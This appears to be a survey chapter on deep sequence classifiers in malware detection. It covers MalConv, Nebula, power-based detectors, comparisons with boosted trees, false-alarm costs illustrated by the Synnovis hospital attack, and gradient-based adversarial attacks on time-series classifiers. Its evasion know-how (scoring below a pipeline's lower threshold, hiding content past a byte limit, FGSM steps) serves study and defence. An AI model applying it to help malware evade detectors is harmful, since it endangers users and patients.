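# Deep Time Series Classifiers in Malware Detection: Adversarial Evasion and Assurance

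## Sequence classifiers, malware detectors and the cost of their errors

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the person whose machine runs it. It may steal data, spy on the user or hand control of the machine to someone else. Ransomware, the main reason hospitals come up in discussions of malware, encrypts files and demands payment for the key. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention*, written for the US standards institute NIST, ranked malware as the most common external threat to most computers.

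Malware detection is the task of telling malicious programs from harmless, or benign, ones. Deep neural networks, which are models with many layers of adjustable numbers fitted to labelled examples, now do part of this work. Many of them treat a program as ordered data: the bytes of its file, or the requests it makes or the electrical power the processor draws while it runs. Malware writers have an obvious reason to attempt adversarial evasion, which means deliberately changing an input when the detector is in use so that it labels a malicious program benign.

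### Ordered data and the models that read it

A time series is an ordered list of numerical measurements, such as power draw sampled a thousand times a second. *Deep Learning For Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns from labelled electrocardiograms of healthy people and heart patients to predict whether a new recording contains a pathology.

The bytes of a program also come in a fixed order, but they are symbols, not measurements. So are the entries in a list of API calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. Power readings of 7 and 8 watts are close and can sensibly be averaged, but the byte values 7 and 8 can stand for unrelated instructions, and nothing lies halfway between "open a file" and "start a process". Networks that process symbols therefore first replace each one with an embedding,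 a short list of numbers that is adjusted during training. Both kinds of input are then rows of numbers in order, and the same designs can process them. A sequence classifier is a model that assigns a label to an ordered input of either kind.

Three designs are common in this field. One is the one-dimensional convolution, which slides a short row of weights, called a filter, along the input. At each position t, it multiplies the weights by the corresponding input values and adds the results and a constant b: y(t) = w(1)·x(t) + … + w(k)·x(t+k−1) + b. With the weights −1 and 1 and b = 0, the input 2, 2, 2, 7, 7 becomes 0, 0, 5, 0, so this filter responds to a sudden rise wherever it occurs. Training sets the weights, and later layers detect patterns in the outputs of earlier ones.

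A recurrent network reads one item x(t) at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state h(t). It updates this state by h(t) = φ(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b), where φ is a fixed non-linear function and the weights W, U and b are the same at every step. The last state depends on the whole input and its order. In long inputs, the influence of early items tends to fade. Later variants reduce this fading but do not eliminate it.

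A transformer compares every position in its input with every other. For each position it computes attention weights, which sum to one, and uses them to mix in information from the rest of the input. The comparison ignores order, so the designer adds a code for each position to the embeddings. In the basic design, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, so a thousand API calls need a million comparisons and a file of a million bytes would need a trillion.

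Whatever its design, the classifier outputs a score. In *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) write the model as f(x) = g(enc(x)). An encoder, enc, turns the input x into a list of numbers, and a final classifier, g, turns that list into a predicted probability that the program is malware. The detector labels the program malware if f(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the vendor can tune. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more malware through.

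### How a product examines a program

Static analysis examines a program's file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program and examines its behaviour, recorded as a trace, an ordered list of what the program did during one execution, such as opening files and starting processes. The program can run in a sandbox, which is an isolated machine for observing programs, or on the endpoint, which is the user's real machine that the security product protects.

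Static analysis finds little in the file on disk if a program downloads or unpacks its harmful code only when it runs. Running the program in a sandbox takes time and covers only some of its possible execution paths. A sandbox run can also miss malware that detects the sandbox and hides its harmful behaviour there.

Commercial products chain these methods together. Vendors keep the details secret, so researchers reconstruct the usual arrangement from public documentation. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, describe three layers in order of rising cost:

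- Signatures, byte patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware. A match means an immediate verdict of malware. An allowlist works in the opposite direction: it holds the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of known benign files. A check takes hundredths of a second.
- A static model, which scores features of the file in a fraction of a second.
- Behavioural analysis of a trace, which often takes several seconds per program.

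Signatures alone are not enough to detect malware because its appearance changes. Microsoft's *Next-generation protection*, a product page for Defender, describes most modern malware as polymorphic, meaning it mutates constantly, and when a defender identifies one variant, another replaces it. Still, Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) reports that the first and fastest layers of Windows Defender caught the vast majority of malware at the time, and only rarer or more advanced threats went on to slower inspection.

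The static model in Ponte and colleagues' pipeline has two thresholds. The system releases programs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends only those in between to behavioural analysis. This saves a great deal of computing, but as Ponte and colleagues point out, it also gives attackers a definite target, because a malicious program that scores below the lower threshold never reaches behavioural analysis.

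There is less agreement on where the last layer should run. Ponte and colleagues place it in a sandbox, on the premises or in the cloud. Kaya and colleagues consider the delay of a sandbox unacceptable for a user who has just clicked on an attachment, so they place the behavioural detector at the endpoint, where it reads the program's trace as it runs. A sandbox verdict can arrive before the program runs on the user's machine, whereas an endpoint verdict arrives after the program has begun to act, by which time ransomware may have encrypted some files. The endpoint product can still quarantine the program, delete files or raise an alert.

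Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) describes a compromise between speed and caution. When the software on the user's machine could not tell whether a file was malware, it locked the file and uploaded it to the cloud for rapid analysis. Nobody could run the file until the result came back, even if it was harmless.

### Counting the errors

A detector's detection rate is the share of malicious programs that it flags at a given threshold, and its false positive rate is the share of benign programs that it flags. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at 1% and report the resulting detection rate. On this measure, Kaya and colleagues found detection rates of about 95% for three published behavioural detectors on sandbox traces, but far lower rates on traces from endpoints.

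A detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% are excellent on a typical test set. If the set contains 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign programs, the detector raises 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms are correct.

Now put the same detector in an organisation whose machines launch 1,000,000 benign programs and 10 malicious ones a day.

| Launches per day | Flagged | Passed | Total |
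|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Benign | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is no worse than before, yet only about one alarm in 1,050 is right. If an analyst needed five minutes for each alarm, a single day's alarms would take more than 800 hours of work. The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = p·D / (p·D + (1 − p)·F),

where p is the share of launches that are malicious (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Improving D hardly helps here. A perfect detection rate would add half a detection a day and leave all 10,000 false alarms in place. For half of the alarms to be right, F would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, or one benign launch in roughly 105,000.

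The example simplifies real life in two ways. First, a model that misclassifies a popular program will probably do so at every launch, so 10,000 false alarms may come from a few dozen programs, and a few dozen allowlist entries would suppress them. Second, earlier layers clear most benign launches before they reach the model. If those layers clear 99%, the model classifies 10,000 benign launches and, at the same 1% rate, raises 100 false alarms. But the rate would probably not stay at 1%, since the remaining launches are the ones the earlier layers could not resolve, and Kaya and colleagues note that such programs tend to be harder to classify than the average program in a test collection. Any report of a false positive rate therefore needs to specify which programs it covers and at which layer of the product.

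### When an error can injure people

An application is security-sensitive if an adversary gains from its errors, and safety-critical if an error can injure someone. Using a model to read electrocardiograms is safety-critical, although usually nobody profits when it misses a heart condition. Filtering out fake restaurant reviews is security-sensitive, but errors don't injure anyone. Both terms describe how a model is used, so the same malware detector is security-sensitive on a gaming computer and also safety-critical on a machine that runs a blood laboratory.

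The distinction affects how well a measured error rate predicts future errors. If a heart monitor misses 5% of cases in a fair sample of patients, it will miss about 5% of similar patients next year, because heart disease does not change to avoid detection. But an attacker can study a malware detector. Even if it catches 95% of ordinary samples, an attacker whose program is caught can change it and try again, then send the version that gets through to thousands of machines. The detection rate on ordinary samples therefore does not limit how often a determined attacker can evade the detector.

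The ransomware attack on Synnovis, a provider of laboratory services, shows the harm a successful attack can do. It struck on 3 June 2024 and significantly affected two large London hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas' and King's College Hospital, as well as family doctors in the south-east of the city, according to NHS England's *NHS London statement on Synnovis ransomware cyber attack* (2024). The two trusts could no longer cross-match blood for transfusions, that is, check a donor's blood against the patient's. They used type O instead, which NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* describes as safe for all patients, and their extra demand contributed to a national shortage of it. By late September, the trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024).

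The reported number of patients harmed by the Synnovis attack rose for a year. Digital Health's *Synnovis attack led to at least five cases of ‘moderate’ patient harm* (2024) gave the local health board's first figures in November. They covered 498 incidents: 114 with low harm, five with moderate harm and none with severe harm. The board was still reviewing 91 events. Two months later, Digital Health's *Synnovis cyber attack caused two cases of severe patient harm* (2025) relayed NHS data obtained by Bloomberg News, which showed two severe cases and 11 moderate ones. A later count by the Health Service Journal, a trade publication, found nearly 600 incidents, 170 of which harmed patient care, including one severe case and 14 moderate ones. The last two counts differ on the number of severe cases, so it is safer to treat the total as uncertain.

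One patient died, and King's College Hospital trust confirmed in 2025 that its investigation had found several contributing factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result" due to the attack (BBC, *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*). Cluley's *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday*, a security company's blog post from October 2026, cites reports that British police are examining whether their inquiry could lead to a charge of unlawful killing.

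The Synnovis case is evidence of what happens to patients when malware disables a laboratory. It is not evidence that anyone evaded a classifier, because neither the NHS statements nor the BBC report covers whether a malware detector at Synnovis examined the ransomware and let it through.

The patients in London were harmed because test results did not arrive and matched blood was not available. A detector can cause the same kind of disruption without an attacker. If it mistakes the program that controls a blood analyser for malware and quarantines it, the analyser stops and patients are left waiting for results. Such a false alarm is a safety failure. Ponte and colleagues mention financial and reputational damage from false alarms, but in a hospital they can also cause injury. Protective software can stop a service in other ways too. In July 2024, a faulty update to a CrowdStrike security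 product crashed Windows machines around the world.

It is therefore hard to choose a threshold on the grounds that missed malware is always worse than a false alarm. In the example above, automatic blocking prevents 9.5 malicious launches a day but interrupts 10,000 benign ones. It is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more than about 1,050 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to believe in an office where a false alarm means a minute's annoyance. In a laboratory, some of the interrupted programs may be ones that patients depend on, and the ratio could be far smaller.

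A hospital can put its clinical programs on an allowlist so that the detector ignores them. Specialised software especially needs this because few other organisations run it, so a vendor is less likely to have listed it already. But an allowlist of hashes recognises only the exact file. An update to the analyser's program changes its hash, and the detector treats the program as unknown again until someone adds the new hash.

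## Why deep networks read programs as sequences

A malware detector can classify a program without processing it in order. The usual alternative is to use a list of features, measurements that an expert has chosen, such as the file's size, the functions it imports from Windows and how often each byte value occurs. The classifier receives only these measurements, which software extracts from the file. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* that the industry's models relied heavily on such features.

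Supporters of deep sequence classifiers argue that the order of bytes or actions carries information that a list of expert-designed features loses. They also claim that a network learns useful patterns during training, so experts don't have to design features, and that its accuracy keeps rising with more labelled programs. How well these claims hold up depends on whether the input is a file, an API-call trace or a recording of power draw.

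### Order, learned features and scale

A backup tool might read a thousand documents, write encrypted copies and then delete a thousand temporary files. Ransomware that encrypts and deletes one document after another can make exactly the same number of each API call. A classifier can distinguish the two programs by the order of their calls, but not by the counts alone.

In a file on disk, however, much of the order is arbitrary. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) explains that only a short header at the start of a Windows program has a fixed place. It points to the main header, which points to everything else, so the code, images and other contents can appear in almost any order. Even the functions within the code can change places if the addresses that refer to them change too. The order of bytes within an instruction or a piece of text matters,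 but the order of large blocks reveals little about what the program will do. This objection does not apply to traces or power recordings, which follow the order of events in time.

The case for learned features is that designing features by hand takes a lot of expert time. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, cite an estimate that an expert needs about ten hours to characterise one malicious file. Malware authors also keep changing their methods, so experts must keep revising the features. A network that takes raw bytes doesn't need feature-extraction software, which is difficult to make reliable because malware often breaks the rules of the file format.

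But nobody chooses which patterns the network learns. Many researchers take their benign examples from a clean installation of Windows, and Raff and Nicholas report that models trained on such files can learn to look for the words "Microsoft Windows" and classify everything else as malware. These models score very well on test files from the same source but are useless elsewhere. Hand-made features can allow similar shortcuts, but an analyst can inspect the list and remove a suspicious entry.

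Programs to learn from are plentiful. One study that Raff and Nicholas cite found that 94% of the applications on 100 million machines were unique to a single machine. A detector must therefore constantly classify files that nobody has examined before, and a method that improves with millions of examples would be valuable.

Experts cannot label all those examples at ten hours a file, so researchers use the verdicts of existing antivirus products. A common rule is to run several dozen products on each file, label it malicious if more than 30% of them flag it and benign if none does, and discard the rest. Raff and Nicholas point out that the discarded files are probably the most important and difficult ones. Enlarging a collection this way mostly adds files of the kind antivirus products already recognise.

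### How MalConv classifies a file

MalConv, which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017, has a simple design. They believed it was the first network to process a raw sequence of more than two million bytes.

MalConv first replaces each byte with eight numbers from an embedding table, so two million bytes become 16 million numbers. The table has 257 rows, one for each of the 256 byte values and one for an end-of-file marker.

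A gated convolution follows. It divides the file into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap, which makes 4,000 windows for two million bytes. In each window t, the network applies 128 pairs of filters. One filter in the pair computes a response a(t), the other computes b(t), and the network combines them as

y(t) = a(t) · σ(b(t)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The second filter thus controls how much of the first filter's response gets through. Nearly all of the network's roughly one million adjustable numbers are in these filters.

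Next, global max pooling keeps only the largest y(t) in the file for each of the 128 pairs. This reduces the two million bytes to 128 numbers, which a small final classifier turns into a probability that the file is malware.

Raff and colleagues tried both the maximum and the average of each filter's responses, and got better results with the maximum. If a filter responds with 8 to one suspicious window and with 0 to the other 3,999, the maximum is 8, while the average is 0.002, which is easily lost among small variations. Evidence of malice is often this sparse, especially when someone has inserted harmful code into an otherwise normal program.

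Training such a network is hard because each file has just one label. A network that generates speech can be corrected at every step by comparing its prediction with the next value in the recording, whereas MalConv gets one correction for two million steps. Raff and colleagues tried to solve this by training on chunks of 500 to 10,000 bytes, each given the label of its file. The resulting models reached accuracies of up to 95%, but often only 65–80% on test data. Most chunks of a malicious file contain ordinary code, so the label "malicious" is wrong for them, and the network could only memorise it.

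Max pooling also addresses the objection about arbitrary order, because shuffling the 4,000 windows would leave the 128 maxima, and therefore the classification, unchanged. But this means MalConv uses order only within 500 bytes, so it is a sequence classifier only in a limited sense. Attempts to capture order over longer distances, with up to 13 layers of convolution or with a recurrent network after the convolution, lowered performance.

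To test the claim about scale, Raff and colleagues trained MalConv on 400,000 files from an antivirus company and then on about two million. They compared it with a byte n-gram model, which checks a file for particular short strings of bytes. One test set came from the same company, and the other combined public malware with Windows and common applications. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts the benign and malicious classes equally.

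| Training files | Model | Company test set | Public test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | MalConv | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| 400,000 | Byte n-grams | 92.5% | 87.0% |
| 2 million | MalConv | 90.9% | 94.0% |
| 2 million | Byte n-grams | 91.6% | 82.6% |

Training on five times as much data raised MalConv's accuracy on both test sets, while the n-gram model got worse on both. This supports the claim about scale, but the simpler model was still slightly ahead on the company's own files. The larger training run took a month on a machine with eight graphics processors. Byte n-grams are a weak baseline, because they too leave out what experts know about program structure.

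### Files of 100 million bytes

MalConv's limit of two million bytes left part of many programs unexamined. In EMBER2018, a public collection of 800,000 labelled Windows files, 14.2% exceed that limit, and the largest has about 271 million bytes. An attacker could also exploit the limit by placing harmful content beyond it. Raff and colleagues removed the limit in a 2020 paper. They describe a 100 MB file as a time series of 100 million steps, although its entries are symbols, not measurements.

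Memory was the obstacle because training software ordinarily stores every filter's response at every position, which makes C·T values for C filters and T positions. It uses these values to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect the error. But max pooling keeps only the largest response from each filter. A small change in any other response has no effect on the output, so its gradient is exactly zero, and only C of the stored values are needed.

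The new procedure finds the winners first and calculates gradients only for them:

1. Switch off the recording of gradients and divide the file into overlapping chunks.
2. Process one chunk at a time, and note each filter's highest response and its position.
3. Whenever a chunk beats the best response so far, replace the old winner.
4. After the last chunk, copy the winning windows into a short new sequence and run the network on that sequence with gradients switched on.

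If W is the width of a window, the new sequence has C·W bytes. With 128 filters and windows of 512 bytes, the later version of MalConv needs at most 65,536 bytes for this step, whether the file has one million bytes or 100 million. Processing time still grows with the length of the file, but memory use does not. In theory, two copied windows could form a pattern where they meet that the original file did not contain and that produces a higher response, but Raff and colleagues never observed this.

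Memory use fell from 128 GB to 1.1 GB, a factor of 116. One pass through the EMBER2018 training files took 70 minutes instead of 21.5 hours, which is 18.4 times faster. The new version also processed 1.4 times as much data, so it was 25.8 times faster per byte.

The network's accuracy was 91.3% when it read the first two million bytes and 91.1% when it read the whole file. Reading the whole file removes an easy way to evade detection, but it did not improve accuracy on ordinary samples.

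What did help was a way to relate distant parts of the file. The use of encryption functions, for example, is more suspicious in a program that also accesses the user's files, and MalConv could not learn this rule if the two signs were in different windows. Raff and colleagues added a second network that condenses the whole file into a list of numbers, g. For each position t, the main network has a list of responses x(t), which it multiplies by

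σ(x(t) · tanh(W·g)).

Here W is a table of learned weights, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The outcome is between 0 and 1, so the content of the whole file can suppress or let through what the network finds at one place. In one malicious file, the addresses of the attacker's servers were more than 6,000 bytes away from the functions for internet access. Ten filters selected those functions when the network used this mechanism, called global channel gating, and none did without it.

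The byte network's accuracy rose to 93.3%. Its ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, rose from 97.3% to 98.0%. Classifiers using expert features reached an AUC of 99.6% on the same collection. On the easier 2017 version, the byte network had reached 99.8% and the expert-feature classifiers 99.9%, so the harder data lowered the byte network's AUC far more.

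Transformers offer another way to relate distant positions. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) adapted a transformer that other researchers had trained on the bytes of images. It limits the number of comparisons by shortening the input with convolution, restricting attention to nearby positions and merging neighbouring positions at six of its 12 layers. They tested it against two convolutional networks, giving each model only the first 50,000 bytes of each file. The transformer was 98.35% accurate, against 97.98% for a network designed at the antivirus company Avast and 95.71% for MalConv, but the Avast network had a slightly higher ROC AUC. The comparison did not include a model with expert features.

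In the same experiment, the transformer seems to have learned to use compression as a shortcut for identifying malware. Eljamal and Hendawi grouped the files by entropy, a measure of how random their bytes look on a scale from 0 to 8. Compressed and encrypted files score near the top. In the highest group, the transformer missed only 0.08% of malware but flagged 14.24% of benign files, compared with 1.94% overall. Malware authors often compress their programs to hide the contents, but many honest developers compress theirs too.

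### Classifying what a program does

API-call traces suit sequence classifiers better because the program performed the actions in the recorded order. They are also much shorter than files when the designer keeps only the calls of interest. A 2016 study by Kolosnjaji and colleagues, which Raff and colleagues describe, tracked only 60 types of call. A convolution detected short patterns in the trace, which were then combined by a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that retains information over longer stretches. The model assigned known malware to families rather than detecting malware.

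Tobiyama, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2016), in *Malware Detection with Deep Neural Network Using Process Behavior*, applied a similar idea to detecting malware on machines that might already be infected. They trained a recurrent network on logs of what each process did, much as one trains a language model on sentences. They then arranged the network's internal states as a small image and used a convolutional network to classify it. The best ROC AUC was 0.96, but it came from only about 150 process logs, which is too few to estimate a false positive rate of 1% or lower with any precision.

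To avoid the fading memory of recurrent networks, Trizna, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Nebula*, used a transformer and gave it more than the names of API calls. Their input is the report that a sandbox or an emulator, a program that imitates Windows, writes about one execution. Nebula processes it in several stages:

- A filter keeps API calls with their arguments and results, file operations, network connections and changes to the registry, the database in which Windows stores its settings.
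- Placeholders replace values that are peculiar to one run or machine, such as hashes, user names and IP addresses.
- The remaining text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000. Nebula keeps the first 512.
- Two transformer layers process the tokens, and a small network turns the result into a score.

Full attention over 512 tokens would need 512², or about 262,000, comparisons. Nebula divides the tokens into eight blocks of 64 and applies attention only within each block, which reduces the number to about 33,000. Tokens in different blocks therefore never attend to each other, and the blocks are combined only in the final classifier, even though Trizna and colleagues present the ability to link distant events as a main advantage of transformers.

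The main dataset contained about 99,000 emulator reports from January 2022 for training and 27,500 from April 2022 for testing. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Nebula detected 57% of the malware in the test set. Neurlux, which combines convolution with an LSTM, detected 42.5%, and two simpler networks detected 31% and 22%. Nebula's ROC AUC of 0.966 sounds far better than its 57% detection rate because the AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce an intolerable number of false alarms.

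On a second dataset, which contained only about 30,000 sequences of API calls, the order reversed. A plain convolutional network detected 90% at the same false positive rate, Neurlux 85% and Nebula at most 83%. Nebula's lead on the first dataset may therefore come as much from the richer input as from attention. Trizna and colleagues also trained every model for at most 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor, so more training could change the ranking, although they saw similar results in initial runs of an hour.

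In their most instructive experiment, they left out the filter and the placeholders. They measured the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is the best value. On held-out reports from the training period, the score was 0.988 without this clean-up and 0.985 with it. On the reports from three months later, it was 0.75 without and 0.91 with. Without the clean-up, the network had learned to rely on memory addresses and similar details specific to a particular run. Experts had to decide what to remove, so in this case the learned features depended on the kind of domain knowledge they were supposed to replace.

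### Power draw and hardware counters

Some detectors use a time series in the strict sense. One source is the processor's hardware performance counters, built-in registers that count events such as failed lookups in fast memory or wrong guesses about which instruction comes next. Software can read them many times a second. Another source is the power that the whole device draws. Both methods rely on the assumption that malicious code changes the machine's work in a way that is visible in the measurements.

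Power monitoring is attractive for medical equipment because manufacturers have to validate a device's software, so hospitals often cannot install antivirus software or even routine updates. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) measured power consumption from outside the device, without changing its hardware or software. Their test devices included a machine for mixing medicines, called a pharmaceutical compounder, that ran an embedded version of Windows XP. The system recognised malware with at least 94% accuracy when it had been trained on that malware, and at least 85% when the malware was unfamiliar. It used conventional classifiers and statistics computed from the power trace, not a deep network.

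A compounder repeats a small set of tasks, so its normal power trace is fairly predictable. Even so, 85–94% is low for continuous monitoring. A detector that gave a verdict every minute with only a 1% false positive rate would raise about 14 false alarms a day on each healthy device.

Detecting malware is much harder on a general-purpose computer because its owner may run anything. Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, ran 962 benign and 962 malicious programs and selected the most predictive counter events. Their best model, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), reached an F1 score of about 85%. On a balanced set, if misses and false alarms were equally common, that score would mean flagging about 15% of benign programs. When they split the programs into training and test sets 1,000 different ways, the random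 forest scored about 81% and the neural network only about 36%.

Zhou and colleagues also explain why earlier results had looked better. Some researchers had put measurements from the same program into both the training and the test set, which lets a model score well by recognising individual programs. As a further test, Zhou's team inserted ransomware into Notepad++, a popular text editor, and the counter-based detectors did not detect it.

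Their central objection applies to any sequence model, however deep. Counters record how much work the processor does and what kind, but whether a program is malicious depends on the purpose of that work and whether the user wanted it. Encryption produces much the same counts in a backup tool as in ransomware, whereas an API-call trace at least shows which files the program encrypted. The objection is weaker for a device like the compounder, where any unfamiliar activity is suspicious whatever its purpose. However, the detector then detects anomalies rather than malice, so it will also flag a legitimate update.

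### The comparison with decision trees

Gradient-boosted decision trees are the strongest competitor to deep networks on Windows files. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a file's features, such as whether it imports a certain function, and outputs a number. Boosting adds up the outputs of many such trees. If F(x) is the score so far for a file with features x, training fits a new tree h to the remaining errors and updates the score to F(x) + η·h(x), where η is a small constant. The trees use the order of a file's contents only if the features encode it.

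The standard features come from EMBER, a series of public datasets. The latest version of these features describes a Windows file with 2,568 numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) lists features such as header fields, byte frequencies, counts of 76 kinds of suspicious text and warnings from failed attempts to parse the file. One feature is the time between a program's compilation and the date of its most recent signing certificate. To learn this feature, a byte network would have to find two dates in different parts of the file, decode them and subtract one from the other.

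EMBER2024 covers more than 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. Joyce and colleagues trained boosted trees on the first 52 weeks and tested them on the last 12. Without any tuning, the trees detected 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. A separate challenge set contains 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first. When these files replaced the ordinary malware, the ROC AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.954, so the trees became about fifteen times as likely to rate a benign file as more suspicious than a malicious one. Their high scores on the ordinary test therefore partly reflect malware that was easy to recognise. Joyce and colleagues did not test a deep network, so EMBER2024 provides a baseline for such networks but does not show that they would fail.

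*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) directly compares 30 static detectors trained on the same set of about 600,000 Windows programs from 2017 or earlier. It tests them on other files from that collection and on files dated from 2019 to 2022. The table shows four of the detectors. BBDNN and NGramConv are convolutional networks that take the first 100 KB and 500 KB of a file, respectively. The times per file are for an ordinary processor and are calculated from the benchmark's speed scores.

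| Detector | F1, same period | F1, 2019–2022 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

MalConv matches the trees on files from the training period but falls far behind on later files, a difference that a researcher who tested only on the earlier files would have missed. The trees also did best against deliberately altered malware, narrowly ahead of BBDNN. Their only disadvantage is speed, because extracting the features takes time, but 0.14 seconds is still quick enough for many uses. Once the features are extracted, training takes four minutes.

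These results have limits. The dates come from timestamps inside the files, which malware authors can forge. The training data were old, and a vendor would retrain long before five years had passed. Transformers needed too many resources to include, so nobody has shown how the 2026 byte transformer would compare with trees under these conditions. In the benchmark's overall score, which weights speed and accuracy equally, BBDNN nearly matches the trees, at 0.85 to 0.86.

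Better features explain part of the trees' lead, but perhaps not all of it. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) compared classifiers on the EMBER features and found that the neural network had a lower ROC AUC than the non-deep models, which the paper calls a common observation in static analysis. So a network may gain nothing from its depth even when it is given expert features.

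The case for replacing expert features with a deep sequence model is weak for static detection of Windows malware. Much of the useful evidence is in the headers, which EMBER's features already describe. Raff and colleagues analyzed 224 files and found that, even in MalConv, about 60% of the regions that drove its decisions were in the main header. Features built on knowledge of the format have also aged better than patterns learned from bytes. The claim about scale remains open, since none of the published tests discussed here compares the two approaches on millions of recent files.

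The case for using a network alongside the trees is stronger. Researchers at Avast, whose work Raff and colleagues summarise, found that a byte network performed nearly as well as the company's production classifier on files of up to 512 KB. Combining the two sets of features improved accuracy by 4%, evidently because the network's features captured information that the experts had missed.

Sequence models are most promising on behavioural traces, where the order of events is meaningful. But Nebula's detection tests compared it with other neural networks. A boosted-tree model could also use some of the order, for instance through counts of which call follows which. Until someone tests such a model on the same traces, it is uncertain how much of Nebula's detection rate requires a deep network.

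## Adversarial changes to numerical time series

Research on adversarial evasion of deep networks began with images. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues made a network misclassify pictures by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Like an image, a recording of power draw is a list of numbers, so an attacker who can alter the readings can use the same method.

### A changed label within a fixed distance

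Let x be a series of T readings, x(1) to x(T), and let C(x) be the label that the classifier assigns to it. An adversarial example is another series x′ for which

C(x′) ≠ C(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a distance, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance allowed. In the maximum norm, the distance is the largest change to any single reading, so ε = 0.1 lets the attacker move every reading by up to 0.1. In the Euclidean norm, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can use all of ε on one large change or spread it over many small ones.

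The definition limits the size of the change because a new label is an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Replacing a healthy person's electrocardiogram with a heart patient's could change the label, but the new label would be right. Researchers therefore assume that any series within ε of the original belongs to the same class. How safe this assumption is depends on the application and the units. In many datasets, each series is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an ε of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation.

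### Following the gradient

Training software adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss J(x, y), which measures how badly the network's output for x matches the label y. An attacker can leave the weights alone and change x to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The label y can be the one the network assigns to x, so the attacker does not need the true label. The gradient ∇J(x, y) contains T numbers, one per reading, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that reading increases. The sign function turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into −1. Multiplying these signs by ε and adding the result to x moves each reading as far as the maximum norm allows, in the direction that increases the loss.

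In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step can overshoot. The basic iterative method takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time. It starts from x₀ = x and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇J(xₙ, y))).

If a reading has moved more than ε from its original value, the clip function puts it back at the limit.

These are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate its gradients. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals.

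### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose the score is s(x) = w(1)·x(1) + … + w(T)·x(T) + b, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the classifier labels a recording malicious if the score is at least 0. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from readings with positive weights and adds ε to those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total is

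ε · (|w(1)| + … + |w(T)|) = 0.1 · 0.05 · T = 0.005 · T.

If no reading changes by more than 0.1, the score can move by 0.12 with 24 readings and by 2.5 with 500. An attacker could therefore reduce a malicious recording's score from 1 to only 0.88 in the short series, but to −1.5 in the long one.

Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If each of the 500 readings moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.005 · √500, or 0.11. A detector can therefore be reliable under ordinary sensor noise and still fail when someone chooses the direction of each change.

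However, longer series are not always easier to attack. In the example, the weights stay the same size as the series grows. If the classifier instead averaged the values, with weights of 1/T, the score could move by at most 0.1 at any length. A longer recording may also contain more evidence of its true class, so its score may start further from the threshold.

### Tests on 85 datasets

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied both gradient attacks to all 85 datasets then in the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series including food measurements, engine noise and household electricity use. For each dataset, they trained a residual network, a convolutional design with shortcuts that carry a signal past a group of layers. They then attacked it by altering only the test series, with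 ε = 0.1.

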